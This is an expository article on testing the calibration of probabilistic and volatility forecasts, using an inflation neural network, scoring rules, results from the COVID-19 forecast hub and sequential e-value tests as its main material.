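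The standard error does not reflect this problem. Because the line passes through the 2020 point, that quarter's residual is nearly zero, and White's widely used formula for unequal noise treats the point as if it had been measured precisely. In this example the reported standard error is about 0.001, which puts the estimated slope of 0.69 hundreds of standard errors below 1, so the test strongly rejects a calibrated forecast.

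Weighting solves this problem, but it makes the 2020 quarter one ordinary value among 160, with a ratio of 100/144, or 0.69. The weighted regression therefore provides almost no information about the warning. Researchers interested in 2020 should report the standardised errors of the warned quarters separately.

### Nobody observes volatility

These tests compare the predicted variance with the squared error because the true variance can't be observed. The squared error equals the true variance on average if the forecast mean is right, but it is a very noisy proxy. For example, if the true variance is 1 and errors are normal, the squared error is below 0.45 half the time and above 3.84 one time in twenty.

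This noise limits how well any forecaster can appear to do. In the example with 160 quarters, the accurate forecaster knows the true variance every quarter, but its Mincer–Zarnowitz regression has an R² of only about 0.28 in the long run. A low R² is therefore weak evidence against a volatility forecast.

In finance, researchers can reduce the noise by using prices from within the day. They add up the squared returns over short intervals to get the realised variance, which approaches the true variation in the price over the day as the intervals get shorter. Christensen, Siggaard and Veliyev (2022), in *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting*, used this measure as the target for volatility forecasts for large US stocks.

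Patton (2011), in *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies*, considered a simple case in which volatility is constant within each day and prices don't jump. Replacing the squared daily return with the sum of the squares of *m* equally spaced intraday returns cuts the proxy's mean squared error from 2*σ*⁴ to 2*σ*⁴/*m*. Half-hour returns, of which there are 13 in a New York Stock Exchange trading day, cut the typical error from 141% of the true variance to 39%, and five-minute returns cut it to 16%. Even the gap between the day's highest and lowest price, suitably scaled, has about a fifth of the squared daily return's mean squared error.

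In Patton and Sheppard's simulations, 100 days of half-hourly returns were about as informative as 1,000 days of squared daily returns.

Macroeconomists have no equivalent. The consumer price index comes out monthly and GDP quarterly, so there are at most three inflation readings per quarter. Even if those three were independent, the typical error would still be 82%. A share's expected return over half an hour is practically zero, so the return itself is the surprise, but monthly inflation is partly predictable. Isolating its surprise requires a forecast for each month, which a network that forecasts the whole quarter doesn't supply. Of the five US series on which Goulet Coulombe and colleagues tested their redesigned network, only share prices allow a much better proxy, from about 63 daily returns per quarter.

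### The R² for absolute errors

Squaring gives the largest errors a great deal of weight, so researchers often use absolute errors instead. But the average absolute error is smaller than the standard deviation. For normal errors the ratio is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so regressing absolute errors on the predicted standard deviation gives a slope of about 0.80 even when the forecast is perfect. The slope is lower when the errors have fatter tails, at 0.64 for Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom. Patton and Sheppard point out that a test for a slope of 1 will almost certainly reject a perfect forecast if the sample is long enough.

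Goulet Coulombe and colleagues' slides from 2023 judge volatility forecasts by an R² for absolute errors, without giving a formula. They list a value of −38 for one rival model. A regression with an intercept can't have a negative R² on the data used to fit it, so the number presumably compares each absolute error directly with the predicted standard deviation *s*:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (|e_t| - s_t)^2}{\sum_t (|e_t| - \overline{|e|})^2}$$

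Under that definition, the measure depends on both ranking and scale. The accurate forecaster in the example scores about 0.29 and the alarmist about −95, so a few greatly exaggerated warnings can produce a very negative value. Leaving out 2020, as the slides do for output growth, removes the quarters most likely to produce such a value.

The measure is also biased towards narrow bands. If the accurate forecaster cut every stated standard deviation by 20%, the score would rise from 0.29 to 0.36. When true volatility is constant, a perfect forecaster scores −0.11, which looks like failure. A positive score is reasonable evidence that predicted volatility tracks the size of the errors, but neither a positive nor a slightly negative score shows whether the stated standard deviations are the right size.

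### Losses that survive a noisy proxy

The bias towards narrow bands is one case of a general problem that Patton analysed. Researchers compare volatility forecasts by averaging a loss, which measures the distance between each predicted variance and the proxy. With many common losses, noise in the proxy gives a wrong forecast a lower average loss than the true variance. The table shows the forecast that minimises each loss if errors are normal and the proxy is the squared error.

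| Loss | Best forecast, relative to the true variance |
|---|---|
| Squared difference between *e*² and *v* (MSE) | 1 |
| QLIKE, defined below | 1 |
| Squared difference between absolute error and predicted standard deviation | 0.64 |
| Absolute difference between *e*² and *v* | 0.45 |
| Squared difference between log *e*² and log *v* | 0.28 |
| Squared proportional error, (*e*²/*v* − 1)² | 3 |

The last row follows from the average of *e*⁴, which is 3*σ*⁴ when errors are normal. The expected loss is then 3*σ*⁴/*v*² − 2*σ*²/*v* + 1, which is lowest at *v* = 3*σ*². A network that predicted three times the true variance would therefore have a lower expected loss than one that predicted the variance correctly.

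In the simple case where volatility is constant within the day, using five-minute returns reduces these distortions to 3% or less, but they remain at full size for an economist who has only squared errors.

Patton calls a loss robust if it ranks any two forecasts the same way, on average, whether one uses the true variance or an unbiased proxy. (A robust loss may still be very sensitive to outliers.) He proved that a loss is robust if and only if, apart from a term that doesn't involve the forecast, the squared error enters it linearly, so that its noise averages out, and the loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true variance. Infinitely many losses qualify, including both used to train the inflation networks. MSE is the only one that depends solely on the difference between proxy and forecast, and QLIKE the only one that depends solely on their ratio.

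### QLIKE

QLIKE, short for quasi-likelihood, starts from the ratio of the squared error to the predicted variance:

$$\text{QLIKE} = r - \log r - 1, \qquad r = \frac{e^2}{v}$$

It is zero when the squared error equals the predicted variance and positive otherwise. Researchers still use it widely. For example, *Linear and Nonlinear Econometric Models versus Machine-Learning Models* (Kılıç, 2026) uses it to compare neural and econometric forecasts for US shares.

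Suppose an error is exactly as large as the true standard deviation. If the forecaster stated a standard deviation ten times too large, *r* is 1/100 and the loss is 0.01 + 4.61 − 1, or about 3.6. If it stated one ten times too small, *r* is 100 and the loss is 100 − 4.61 − 1, or about 94. Under QLIKE, understating the standard deviation tenfold therefore produces about 26 times the loss of overstating it tenfold.

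QLIKE has the same asymmetry as the log score for normal forecasts, because it equals twice that score apart from terms that don't involve the predicted variance. For the same reason, training the redesigned inflation network amounted to minimising QLIKE.

With normal errors, even a perfect variance forecast has an average QLIKE of 1.27, because squared errors scatter around the variance. Only differences between forecasters' scores are therefore informative. An error of exactly zero makes QLIKE infinite, but the researcher can avoid this by comparing *e*²/*v* + log *v*, which gives the same differences.

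A network could have a better QLIKE than its rivals in 2020 even if its predicted volatility was far too large. If the inflation forecast missed by 10 points, a network that predicted a standard deviation of 300, or 30 times the miss, would have a loss of 5.8, while a rival that predicted 1 would have a loss of 94. The lower loss would show that the network's warning was better than none, but not that it was calibrated.

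MSE, the other well-known robust loss, instead penalizes a forecaster far more for exaggerating a crisis than for missing one. If the true variance is 1, a predicted standard deviation ten times too large means a predicted variance of 100 and adds 99², or 9,801, to the expected loss. A predicted standard deviation ten times too small adds only 0.98.

Such conflicts also arise with real data. Patton compared two forecasts of the volatility of IBM's shares over 2,500 trading days. One was the average squared return over the past 60 days, and the other, RiskMetrics, gave more weight to recent days. RiskMetrics did significantly better under QLIKE when realised variance was the proxy, while the 60-day average did slightly better under MSE. Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark (2020) showed in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions* that two robust losses can even give completely contradictory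 rankings, and they object to using only robust losses. This is compatible with Patton's result, which guarantees that the true variance beats any other forecast under every robust loss, but the ranking of two imperfect forecasts can differ from one loss to another.

QLIKE still has advantages over MSE for volatility. In Patton and Sheppard's simulations, it was generally the best of the robust losses at detecting which of two forecasts was more accurate. Tests based on MSE also become unreliable when returns have fat tails, as they usually do.

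A huge loss in one quarter doesn't make a comparison significant, however. The usual test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995, divides the average difference in loss by its standard error. Suppose two forecasters have equal losses in 159 quarters and differ by 90 in one quarter of 2020. The average difference is 90/160, or 0.56, and its standard error is also 0.56, because the one large value inflates both. The test statistic is 1, well below the usual threshold of 1.96, and it would still be 1 if the difference were 9,000.

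## What can a few crisis quarters prove?

One quarter of 2020 can dominate a forty-year average without making it statistically significant, which is a reason to study the crisis quarters separately. Whether this is valid depends on how one picks the quarters.

### Picking quarters by forecast or by outcome

The PIT of an ideal forecast is independent of the information behind the forecast. So for any selection rule *A* that uses only such information,

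$$P(\text{PIT} \le u \mid A) = u$$

The rule for selecting quarters could be that the network's predicted standard deviation was more than three times its usual level, or that credit spreads were wide. Under either rule, correct 95% intervals contain 95% of the outcomes in the selected quarters, apart from chance variation.

Selecting quarters by their outcomes destroys this property. Suppose that outcomes follow a standard normal distribution and that the forecaster states exactly this distribution every quarter. The forecasts are then perfect, and their 95% intervals run from −1.96 to 1.96. If an economist keeps only the outcomes beyond ±2, none of them fall inside the intervals, and the forecaster looks overconfident. If the economist drops those outcomes instead, 99.5% of the rest fall inside, and the forecaster looks too cautious.

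The National Bureau of Economic Research decides which US quarters belong to a recession only after the event. If a test is limited to recessions, economic outcomes therefore partly determine which quarters it includes, even when the forecasts are for inflation.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, study what happens when people judge forecasts only after extreme events. In their simulation, each outcome is the sum of a predictable part with a variance of 1/3 and noise with a variance of 2/3. A perfect forecaster knows the predictable part. An unconditional one always gives the long-run distribution. An "extremist" knows the predictable part but deliberately adds 2.5 to it every time. Lower scores are better:

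| Forecaster | Squared error, all outcomes | Squared error, highest 5% | Log score, all outcomes | Log score, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist forecaster scores by far the worst overall and the best when only the highest outcomes are counted. This reversal disappears when most of the variation is predictable, but Lerch and colleagues suggest that outcomes in fields such as macroeconomics are hard enough to predict for the reversal to matter.

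Forecasts that exaggerate uncertainty benefit in the same way. Suppose outcomes are standard normal and a forecaster gives a standard deviation of 3 every quarter. Over all quarters, its average log score is 0.65 worse than that of a correct forecast. Among outcomes beyond ±2, however, its average is better, at 2.34 against 3.79 (lower is better).

The reversal also occurs in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared real-time forecasts of US output growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. One model was an autoregression, which forecasts a variable from its own past, with a constant variance. Another had drifting coefficients and stochastic volatility, meaning that its variance changed over time. For current-quarter growth, the stochastic volatility model had the better log score over the whole period, at 0.83 against 1.04 (lower is better). In the roughly one quarter in ten with growth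 below 0.1%, the constant-variance model was better, at 1.63 against 2.02. Its bands were generally wider, which helped in the worst quarters even though it had no way of recognising them. Scoring only the high-inflation quarters also made all four models in the study look better at forecasting inflation four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, which makes no sense.

### Scores that emphasise extreme outcomes

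One might instead keep every quarter and multiply each score by a weight *w*(*y*) that is larger for extreme outcomes. This has the same flaw. If the true density is *g*, the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting

$$f(y) = \frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{\int w(x)\,g(x)\,dx}$$

With a weight of 1 beyond ±2 and 0 elsewhere, the best strategy is to state that ordinary outcomes are impossible.

In 2011 the econometrician Cees Diks and colleagues proposed a score that avoids this, the censored likelihood score. For a region of interest *R*, such as the outcomes beyond ±2, it is

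$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} -\log f(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is in } R \\ -\log\big(1 - P_f(R)\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *P_f*(*R*) is the probability that the forecast gives to the region. Ordinary outcomes still count, but only as "not extreme". A forecaster who gives extremes too much probability therefore pays a small penalty in every ordinary quarter. In the example above, the correct forecast has an expected score of 0.22, and the one with a standard deviation of 3 has 0.78, so the correct forecast wins again.

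Diks and colleagues also proposed a conditional version, which compares only the shape of the forecasts inside the region. Holzmann and Klar extended this approach to other proper scores in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016). Under such scores, two forecasts that are proportional to each other in the region score the same, even if one puts the chance of an extreme quarter at 2% and the other at 40%. The conditional version is therefore a poor choice for judging warnings, which consist largely of raising that chance.

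Economists can also weight the CRPS by counting only the thresholds in the region, which restored the sensible ranking in Lerch and colleagues' US data. This works when the region is a single tail but can fail for other regions. A 2023 working paper by de Punder, Diks and colleagues gives an example with outcomes between 0 and 3, where only the middle third matters. One forecast has exactly the right distribution there. Another gives the middle third a probability of 60% instead of the correct 40%, yet gets a better weighted CRPS. This happens because the score uses cumulative probabilities, which also depend on how a forecast divides the remaining probability between low and high outcomes.

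The published version, *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2026), offers a general solution. It replaces every outcome outside the region with a single label, then applies any strictly proper score to the result. The region can include both tails, which suits an inflation forecaster worried about both falling prices and price spikes. The paper also proves that a likelihood ratio test built this way is the most powerful test for the region.

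No weighting can make up for a lack of crises, however. Lerch and colleagues simulated samples of 100 outcomes and set the threshold so far out that often no outcome exceeded it. In those samples, the weighted scores depended only on the probability each forecast assigned to exceeding the threshold, so the forecast with the thinner tail scored better, even when the true distribution had a fat tail. An economist who applied such a score to the calm years from 2010 to 2019 would tend to favour whichever model assigned the lowest probability to a crisis.

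### Leaving out 2020

Many economists leave 2020 out of their evaluations. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, for example, covers 2007 to mid-2024 but omits 2020 "to avoid contaminating estimates with the COVID shock".

There is a good case for leaving the crisis quarters out when ranking models. If a forecaster misses by 1 point in each of 158 quarters and by 10 points in each of two quarters of 2020, those two quarters account for 56% of the total squared error. The ranking then depends mostly on luck in a situation that may never recur. A central bank choosing a model for ordinary years would learn more from the other 158 quarters.

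The same omission can hide the main calibration problem. In the earlier example of 144 calm and 16 turbulent quarters, with standard deviations of 1 and 4 points, suppose a forecaster always states a standard deviation of 1 point. Its 95% intervals should miss about 7 outcomes in the calm quarters and 10 in the turbulent ones, or almost 11% overall. If an economist drops the turbulent quarters, the expected miss rate falls to 5%, and a forecaster that never warns of greater uncertainty looks perfectly calibrated.

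Dropping 2020 is only partly a selection by outcome, because people knew by April 2020 that something extraordinary was happening. A rule such as "skip all forecasts made after governments close businesses" would have removed the second quarter without looking at any outcome. But it would not have removed the first quarter, and someone would have had to choose it beforehand, because an economist who writes it in 2021 already knows which of the past decade's alarming news stories mattered.

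Goulet Coulombe argues in defence that the network's own warning would have led a user to discard its late 2020 forecasts. Discarding them for that reason selects quarters by their forecasts, which is a fair way to test the forecasts that remain but leaves the warnings untested. The simplest remedy is to report results with and without 2020 and to list the standardised error of each omitted quarter.

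### What two warned quarters can show

The network's paper reports very wide bands for two quarters of 2020. If the bands were calibrated, each 68% interval would have a 32% chance of missing the outcome, and both would miss with probability 0.32², or 0.10. Even two misses would therefore not reject calibration at the 5% level. Two misses of 95% intervals would, because their probability is only 0.0025. But coverage in two quarters can't show that the bands were too wide, because calibrated 68% intervals would both contain the outcome 46% of the time. Rejecting calibration at the 5% level would take eight hits in a row with 68% intervals, or 59 with 95% intervals.

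The size of the errors is much more informative. Add the squares of the two standardised errors, *z*₁ and *z*₂. If the forecasts are correct and the errors are normal and independent, then

$$P(z_1^2 + z_2^2 < x) = 1 - e^{-x/2}$$

The sum is below 0.103 only 5% of the time and above 5.99 only 5% of the time. A sum below the first limit suggests that the bands were too wide, and a sum above the second that they were too narrow. The table shows how often each test would detect an error in the stated standard deviation:

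| Stated standard deviation, relative to the true one | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 97% |
| One third | 72% |
| Half | 47% |
| Twice | 19% |
| Three times | 37% |
| Five times | 72% |
| Ten times | 99% |

A test on two quarters would therefore almost certainly detect a tenfold exaggeration but usually miss a threefold one. Exaggeration is harder to detect than overconfidence because small errors are common even when the true standard deviation is large. Detecting a threefold exaggeration four times out of five takes four warned quarters, and detecting a twofold one that often takes about eight.

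This test could settle part of the argument about the inflation network. Suppose the network missed by 10 points in both quarters. If its stated standard deviation was 12, the sum is 1.39, almost exactly the median for a correct forecaster. If the standard deviation was 300, the sum is 0.002, and a correct forecaster would get a sum that small about once in 900 tries. Anyone with the two forecasts and the two values cut off from the paper's chart could do this calculation in a minute.

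The result would still need some caution. Fat-tailed distributions produce more very small errors as well as more very large ones. If the errors follow Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, a correct forecaster's sum falls below 0.103 about 12% of the time instead of 5%. The two quarters were also consecutive and part of the same pandemic. If they amount to only one independent observation, the chance of detecting a tenfold exaggeration falls from 99% to 47%.

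Selection among models also weakens the evidence, because economists discuss this network partly for what it did in 2020. If researchers had tried 20 designs, each with an independent 10% chance of widening its bands in the right quarters by accident, the chance of at least one doing so would have been 88%. No test on the same two quarters can correct for this unless the researchers also report the designs that failed.

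Answering finer questions takes far more data. Suppose the true coverage of nominal 68% intervals is 42%, which happens when the stated standard deviation is about 55% of the true one. A two-sided 5% test requires about 26 independent quarters to have an 80% chance of detecting this shortfall. A test that uses the size of the errors requires only about 10 if the errors are normally distributed. If the model gives a warning in one quarter out of ten, collecting 26 warnings takes 65 years.

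### Do more countries or series help?

Researchers could add forecasts for other countries and other variables, but the pandemic affected them all at once. If *n* observations all have the same correlation *ρ* with one another, their average is only as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 100 series this gives:

| Correlation | Equivalent number of independent series |
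|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 17 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |

However many series one adds, the total can never exceed 1/*ρ*. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand series are still worth about two.

A test of stated volatility averages squared standardised errors, so how much pooling helps depends on the correlation between the squares. If two normal errors have a correlation of 0.7, their squares have a correlation of 0.49. Pooling therefore helps somewhat more than the correlation between the errors themselves would suggest.

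Adding crises provides much more evidence than adding countries. If series have a correlation of 0.5 within each crisis and none between crises, 20 series in each of five crises provide about as much information as 9.5 independent observations, while 100 series in a single crisis provide about as much as 2. Researchers could test the network on the oil shocks of the 1970s, the financial crisis and the inflation of 2022 if they retrained it on earlier data each time. However, the networks for the 1970s would have very little training data.

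Neighbouring quarters overlap in information too. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* has only 13 to 17 quarters after the pandemic and treats its results for them as suggestive, partly because persistent differences between models reduce the effective sample. If the correlation between one quarter's difference and the next is 0.5 and fades geometrically over longer gaps, 14 quarters provide less information than five independent ones.

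### The record from COVID-19

Epidemiologists have a far larger record of forecasts during a shock. In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly probabilistic forecasts from many teams before the outcomes were known. The Hub also combined these forecasts into an ensemble and ran a baseline that repeated the latest weekly count and based its uncertainty on past weekly changes.

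Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, assessed 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths, up to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks. These are some of the results for the 50 states:

| Model | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| UMass-MechBayes | 56% | 93% |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 70% | 91% |
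| Hub ensemble | 53% | 90% |
| Baseline | 51% | 88% |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 41% | 84% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 9% | 31% |

Only the top three of the 28 models reached 90%. DeepGLEAM and DeepCOVID, which both use deep learning, erred in opposite directions at the 50% level. Neural networks were therefore not uniformly overconfident, though two models are too few for a general conclusion.

Forecasts of new cases were worse. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated about 9.7 million of them. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, even the ensemble's intervals for the following week covered less than half of the case numbers across the states and territories. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted,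 the ensemble's 95% intervals missed the case numbers in most places at every horizon.

Growth phases are identified partly by the outcomes themselves, so even ideal forecasts would have lower coverage there. But this effect is limited. Ideal 95% intervals miss 5% of all outcomes in the long run, so weeks in which they miss more than half can make up at most a tenth of the record. The clearest evidence of overconfidence is coverage over the whole period, which involves no selection. Only one team's 95% intervals reached 90% coverage at the national, state and county levels, and that team stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave. Coverage for some teams was as low as 23%.

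Selection also complicates another of Lopez and colleagues' findings. The baseline always predicted no change, but it beat most teams while cases were rising or falling fast because its intervals were wider. When weeks are picked for rapid change, wide intervals have the same advantage as the extremist's forecasts in the simulation. Cramer and colleagues also warn that evaluating only turning points may reward models that regularly predict extreme changes. They still examined several waves. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of outcomes in North Dakota and Florida, but at least 95% in Louisiana and Michigan, where the intervals were very wide.

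The models also tended to forecast too few deaths as a wave grew and too many as it faded, a pattern that averages can hide. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld, 2021) describes the same problem for seasonal influenza. A cautious forecaster's PITs are too high before the peak and too low after it, so the errors can partly cancel in a pooled histogram. The paper therefore corrects each forecast using PITs from within three weeks of the same date in other seasons, which improved the log score of almost all 27 forecasters for forecasts one to four weeks ahead. Grouping by date is legitimate because the date is known beforehand, but economists can't group crisis forecasts this way because crises don't follow a calendar.

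Forecast intervals still covered too few outcomes after 2020. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, the US influenza ensemble's 95% intervals covered 86% of outcomes one week ahead and 78% four weeks ahead in the second season. While hospitalisations were rising and peaking that winter, only one model kept its coverage above 80%, and its name indicates that it relied on human judgment. Good early results also did not guarantee good later ones. *Modeling and forecasting the COVID‐19 pandemic time‐series data* reports that the CDC ensemble's intervals for deaths one week ahead did well in May and June 2020, but that most models struggled from August to December.

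Millions of forecasts amount to fewer independent tests, because many places had the same waves at the same time. In Lopez and colleagues' study, the ensemble's relative scores were similar in neighbouring states (Moran's I, a measure of spatial correlation, was 0.36). If misses had a correlation of 0.3 across 50 states, those states would provide about as much evidence each week as three independent ones. Even so, dozens of weeks and several waves provide much more evidence than two quarters of inflation.

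The record shows that many forecasters' stated uncertainty was too small when conditions changed quickly. It is weaker evidence on whether their warnings were calibrated, since forecasters did not pick out the growth phases and waves in advance. A better test would sort the Hub's forecasts by their width relative to each model's usual width, then check coverage in the widest group. Researchers could fix the rules before seeing the outcomes. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* used an evaluation plan deposited on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts, and also found coverage generally below the nominal level.

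### Simulated breaks

Economists can create as many artificial crises as they like. They might fit a model of the economy to data up to 2019, make its shocks five times as large for two quarters or change one of its coefficients, and then use it to generate both the network's inputs and the inflation that follows. If the frozen network issues warnings in 1,000 independent simulated crises, the measured coverage of its 68% intervals has a standard error of only about 1.5 percentage points.

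In a simulation, unlike in history, an economist can also repeat the same quarter with different shocks. The spread of the outcomes is the noise. The economist can then check whether the network's *h*, which is supposed to measure noise, matches that spread or also includes the network's own errors.

A simulated crisis is a weaker test than a real one because it follows rules that somebody chose. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (Rama, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a neural network trained to obey the equations of an epidemic against a conventional simulation of the same equations. On artificial epidemics generated from a simpler version of those equations, both methods beat a simple baseline. The conventional model was slightly more accurate, and the network was overconfident. On deaths in London's first COVID-19 wave, both did worse than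 the baseline, and the network now had smaller errors than the conventional model. The researchers had deliberately left out lockdowns and other changes in behaviour, which were present in London but not in the artificial epidemics.

Some results from epidemic forecasting are more encouraging. *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* (2025) bases its forecasts on artificial outbreaks. On real US COVID-19 data from after August 2020, coverage roughly matched the nominal level, though it was slightly low for intervals of 80% and above, which matter most for extreme outcomes. *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting* (2026) trained models on earlier respiratory diseases, artificial outbreaks or both, without any COVID-19 data, and tested them on US cases from June 2020 to December 2022. An inflation network could similarly train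 on artificial crises and data to 2019, then be tested on 2020, although its designers would still know what happened that year.

A failure in simulation is more informative than a success. If a network's bands are ten times too wide in simulated recessions that resemble those in its training data, there is little reason to trust their width in a real shock. If the bands are the right width in every simulation, this supports the network's warnings only for the kinds of break that were simulated. Simulated crises written in 2019 would probably have included oil shocks and bank failures, but not a government-ordered shutdown followed by a record rebound one quarter later.

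## How can calibration be monitored while the data arrive?

A central bank that adopts a new forecaster gets one more outcome every month or quarter. It can't wait forty years for a full sample, and it will check the results as they arrive, most closely after a shock. But the tests described so far assume that the bank tests only once, on a sample whose length it chose in advance.

### Why repeated testing goes wrong

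Suppose an economist tests a perfect forecaster for bias after every quarter, using all the standardised errors so far. Each test has a 5% chance of a false rejection, but the chance of at least one is about 14% after five quarters, 25% after 20 and 32% after 50. If the economist keeps testing for long enough, a false rejection is certain.

Running a test only once does not keep its p-value valid if the timing depends on the data. Statisticians call this optional stopping. An economist who runs a test in autumn 2020 because the forecasts have gone badly wrong will get a p-value that is too small. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, give the example of a weather forecaster who plans a one-year test and notices a strong bias after six months. An ordinary p-value calculated then is invalid. If the forecaster waits until the end of the year,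 the bias may have reversed, and the PITs for the whole year may look uniform.

### Evidence as a bet

An e-value measures evidence against a hypothesis. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. One can think of it as the payoff from a $1 bet against the forecaster, at odds that are fair if the forecaster is right. Vladimir Vovk and Ruodu Wang proposed the name in 2021, but Abraham Wald used the idea in the 1940s.

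An economist who reinvests all the winnings in the next bet ends up with the product of the e-values. If the forecasts are calibrated, the expected value of this product next quarter is at most its value now. A non-negative process that starts at 1 and has this property is a test martingale (strictly, a supermartingale, because its expected value may also fall). In 1939 Jean Ville proved that

$$P\left(\text{the product ever reaches } \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha$$

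To see why, suppose the economist stops as soon as the product reaches 20. Fair bets can't raise the expected wealth above $1, whatever the stopping rule. If the product reached 20 with probability above 1/20, the expected wealth would exceed $1. So the economist can check after every release, stop at any time and still have at most a 5% chance of rejecting a calibrated forecaster.

### Betting on the PIT

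When forecasts are calibrated, the PIT is uniform, so any probability density between 0 and 1 is a fair bet. Its average height is 1, and the payoff is its height at the PIT that occurs. The shape determines which failures pay. For example, the Beta(0.5, 0.5) density is

$$f(u) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{u(1-u)}}$$

This bet is U-shaped, so it gains when the forecast bands are too narrow. For normal forecasts, it gains whenever the outcome is more than about 1.2 stated standard deviations from the mean. A PIT of 0.5 multiplies the evidence by 0.64, while a PIT of 0.99 multiplies it by 3.2, so three such misses in a row raise it to 33 and four raise it to 105. The fall in prices in spring 2020, with a PIT of 0.00007 under the illustrative 2% forecast, would multiply the evidence by 38, enough to pass 20 on its own.

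A fixed bet makes money only from the kind of failure its designer expected. Arnold and colleagues therefore let past PITs choose the bet:

1. Fit a beta distribution to all earlier PITs by maximum likelihood. Depending on its two parameters, *a* and *b*, its density can be flat, tilted, U-shaped or humped.
2. Evaluate the fitted density at the new PIT, *u*. The e-value is *u*^(*a*−1) (1−*u*)^(*b*−1) / B(*a*, *b*), where B is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1.
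3. Multiply the running product by this e-value.
4. Reject calibration if the product has reached 1/*α*, which is 20 for a 5% test and 100 for a 1% test.

The bet is fair even if the fit is poor, because the fit uses only earlier PITs. A beta distribution fitted to very few PITs is unstable, so Arnold and colleagues set the first ten e-values to 1.

In simulations with 360 forecasts, the beta bets were better than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at detecting a wrong spread but worse at detecting bias. Spread matters more for uncertainty bands. The bets were competitive only when the tester could reject calibration as soon as the running product crossed the threshold. When only the final product counted, they detected miscalibration less often than the classical tests.

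### Slow to react after a calm period

After a long run of calibrated forecasts, the fitted density is nearly flat, so its value at the next PIT will be about 1, whatever that PIT is. The table shows how a product that starts at 1 would change over a run of PITs of 0.99. The adaptive bet is first fitted to 40 evenly spread PITs.

| Misses in a row | Fixed Beta(0.5, 0.5) bet | Adaptive bet |
|---|---|---|
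| 1 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 33 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 105 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 335 | 11 |
| 6 | 1,072 | 32 |

The first miss slightly lowers the adaptive product because the 40 even PITs had produced a very slight hump. The product passes 20 only at the sixth miss, and a shock like that of 2020 may be over by then.

The fixed bet has a different weakness, because it loses money while the forecasts are good. After 40 calibrated quarters, its product would typically be about 0.003, and it would then need eight misses in a row to pass 20. The adaptive bet loses much less in calm periods. An economist who mainly fears sudden breaks could split the $1 between the two bets, since an average of e-values is also an e-value.

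The adaptive method also needs a warm-up period. If someone had started monitoring the inflation network in the first quarter of 2020 with no earlier PITs, the method would not have placed a real bet until the third quarter of 2022.

Arnold and colleagues also skip any PIT of exactly 0 or 1, because the fit breaks down there. They argue that this hardly matters if such values are rare. But with a normal forecast, ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the PIT to exactly 1 when the outcome is more than about 8.3 stated standard deviations above the mean, so the test ignores the worst misses. Limiting PITs to a range such as 0.0001 to 0.9999 before betting would keep some of that evidence, and the bet would remain valid if rescaled to keep its expected value at or below 1.

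### When the evidence falls

A shrinking product doesn't mean the forecasts have improved. Arnold and colleagues tested weather forecasts for 22 German stations, using a more flexible density than the beta. For wind gusts in Schwerin a day ahead, the product exceeded 10 million at the end of 2011 and was close to zero by early 2014. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the direction had changed, so bets based on the old direction shrank the product. The PIT histogram for the whole period looked almost flat. By Ville's inequality, the 2011 rejection remains valid even though the product later fell.

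### Horizons above one step

Forecasts for several months ahead overlap, so Arnold and colleagues split forecasts *h* months ahead into *h* interleaved series, as Diebold and colleagues did. For a 12-month horizon, one series contains every January forecast, another every February forecast, and so on. Unlike Diebold and colleagues, they then bet on each series separately and average the products across the series.

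This average isn't a test martingale, and Ville's inequality doesn't apply to it. A valid rule averages the highest value each series has reached and multiplies the threshold by *e* log *h*, where *e* is 2.718. For a 1% test, the threshold rises from 100 to about 299 at three months, 487 at six and 675 at twelve. Each series also has less data to learn from. With twelve series, each has only about 15 of the 175 monthly forecasts.

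### Inflation in three economies

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, applied this method to forecasts of year-on-year consumer price inflation one, three, six and twelve months ahead. They had 470 one-month forecasts for the United States from 1986, 305 for Switzerland from 2000 and 175 for the euro area from late 2010, all ending in April 2025. They re-estimated the models every month using data up to that month.

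The nine models were:

- two no-change forecasts, one with a normal distribution around the latest inflation rate and one that treats the last 20 monthly rates as equally likely
- the average of the last 20 months
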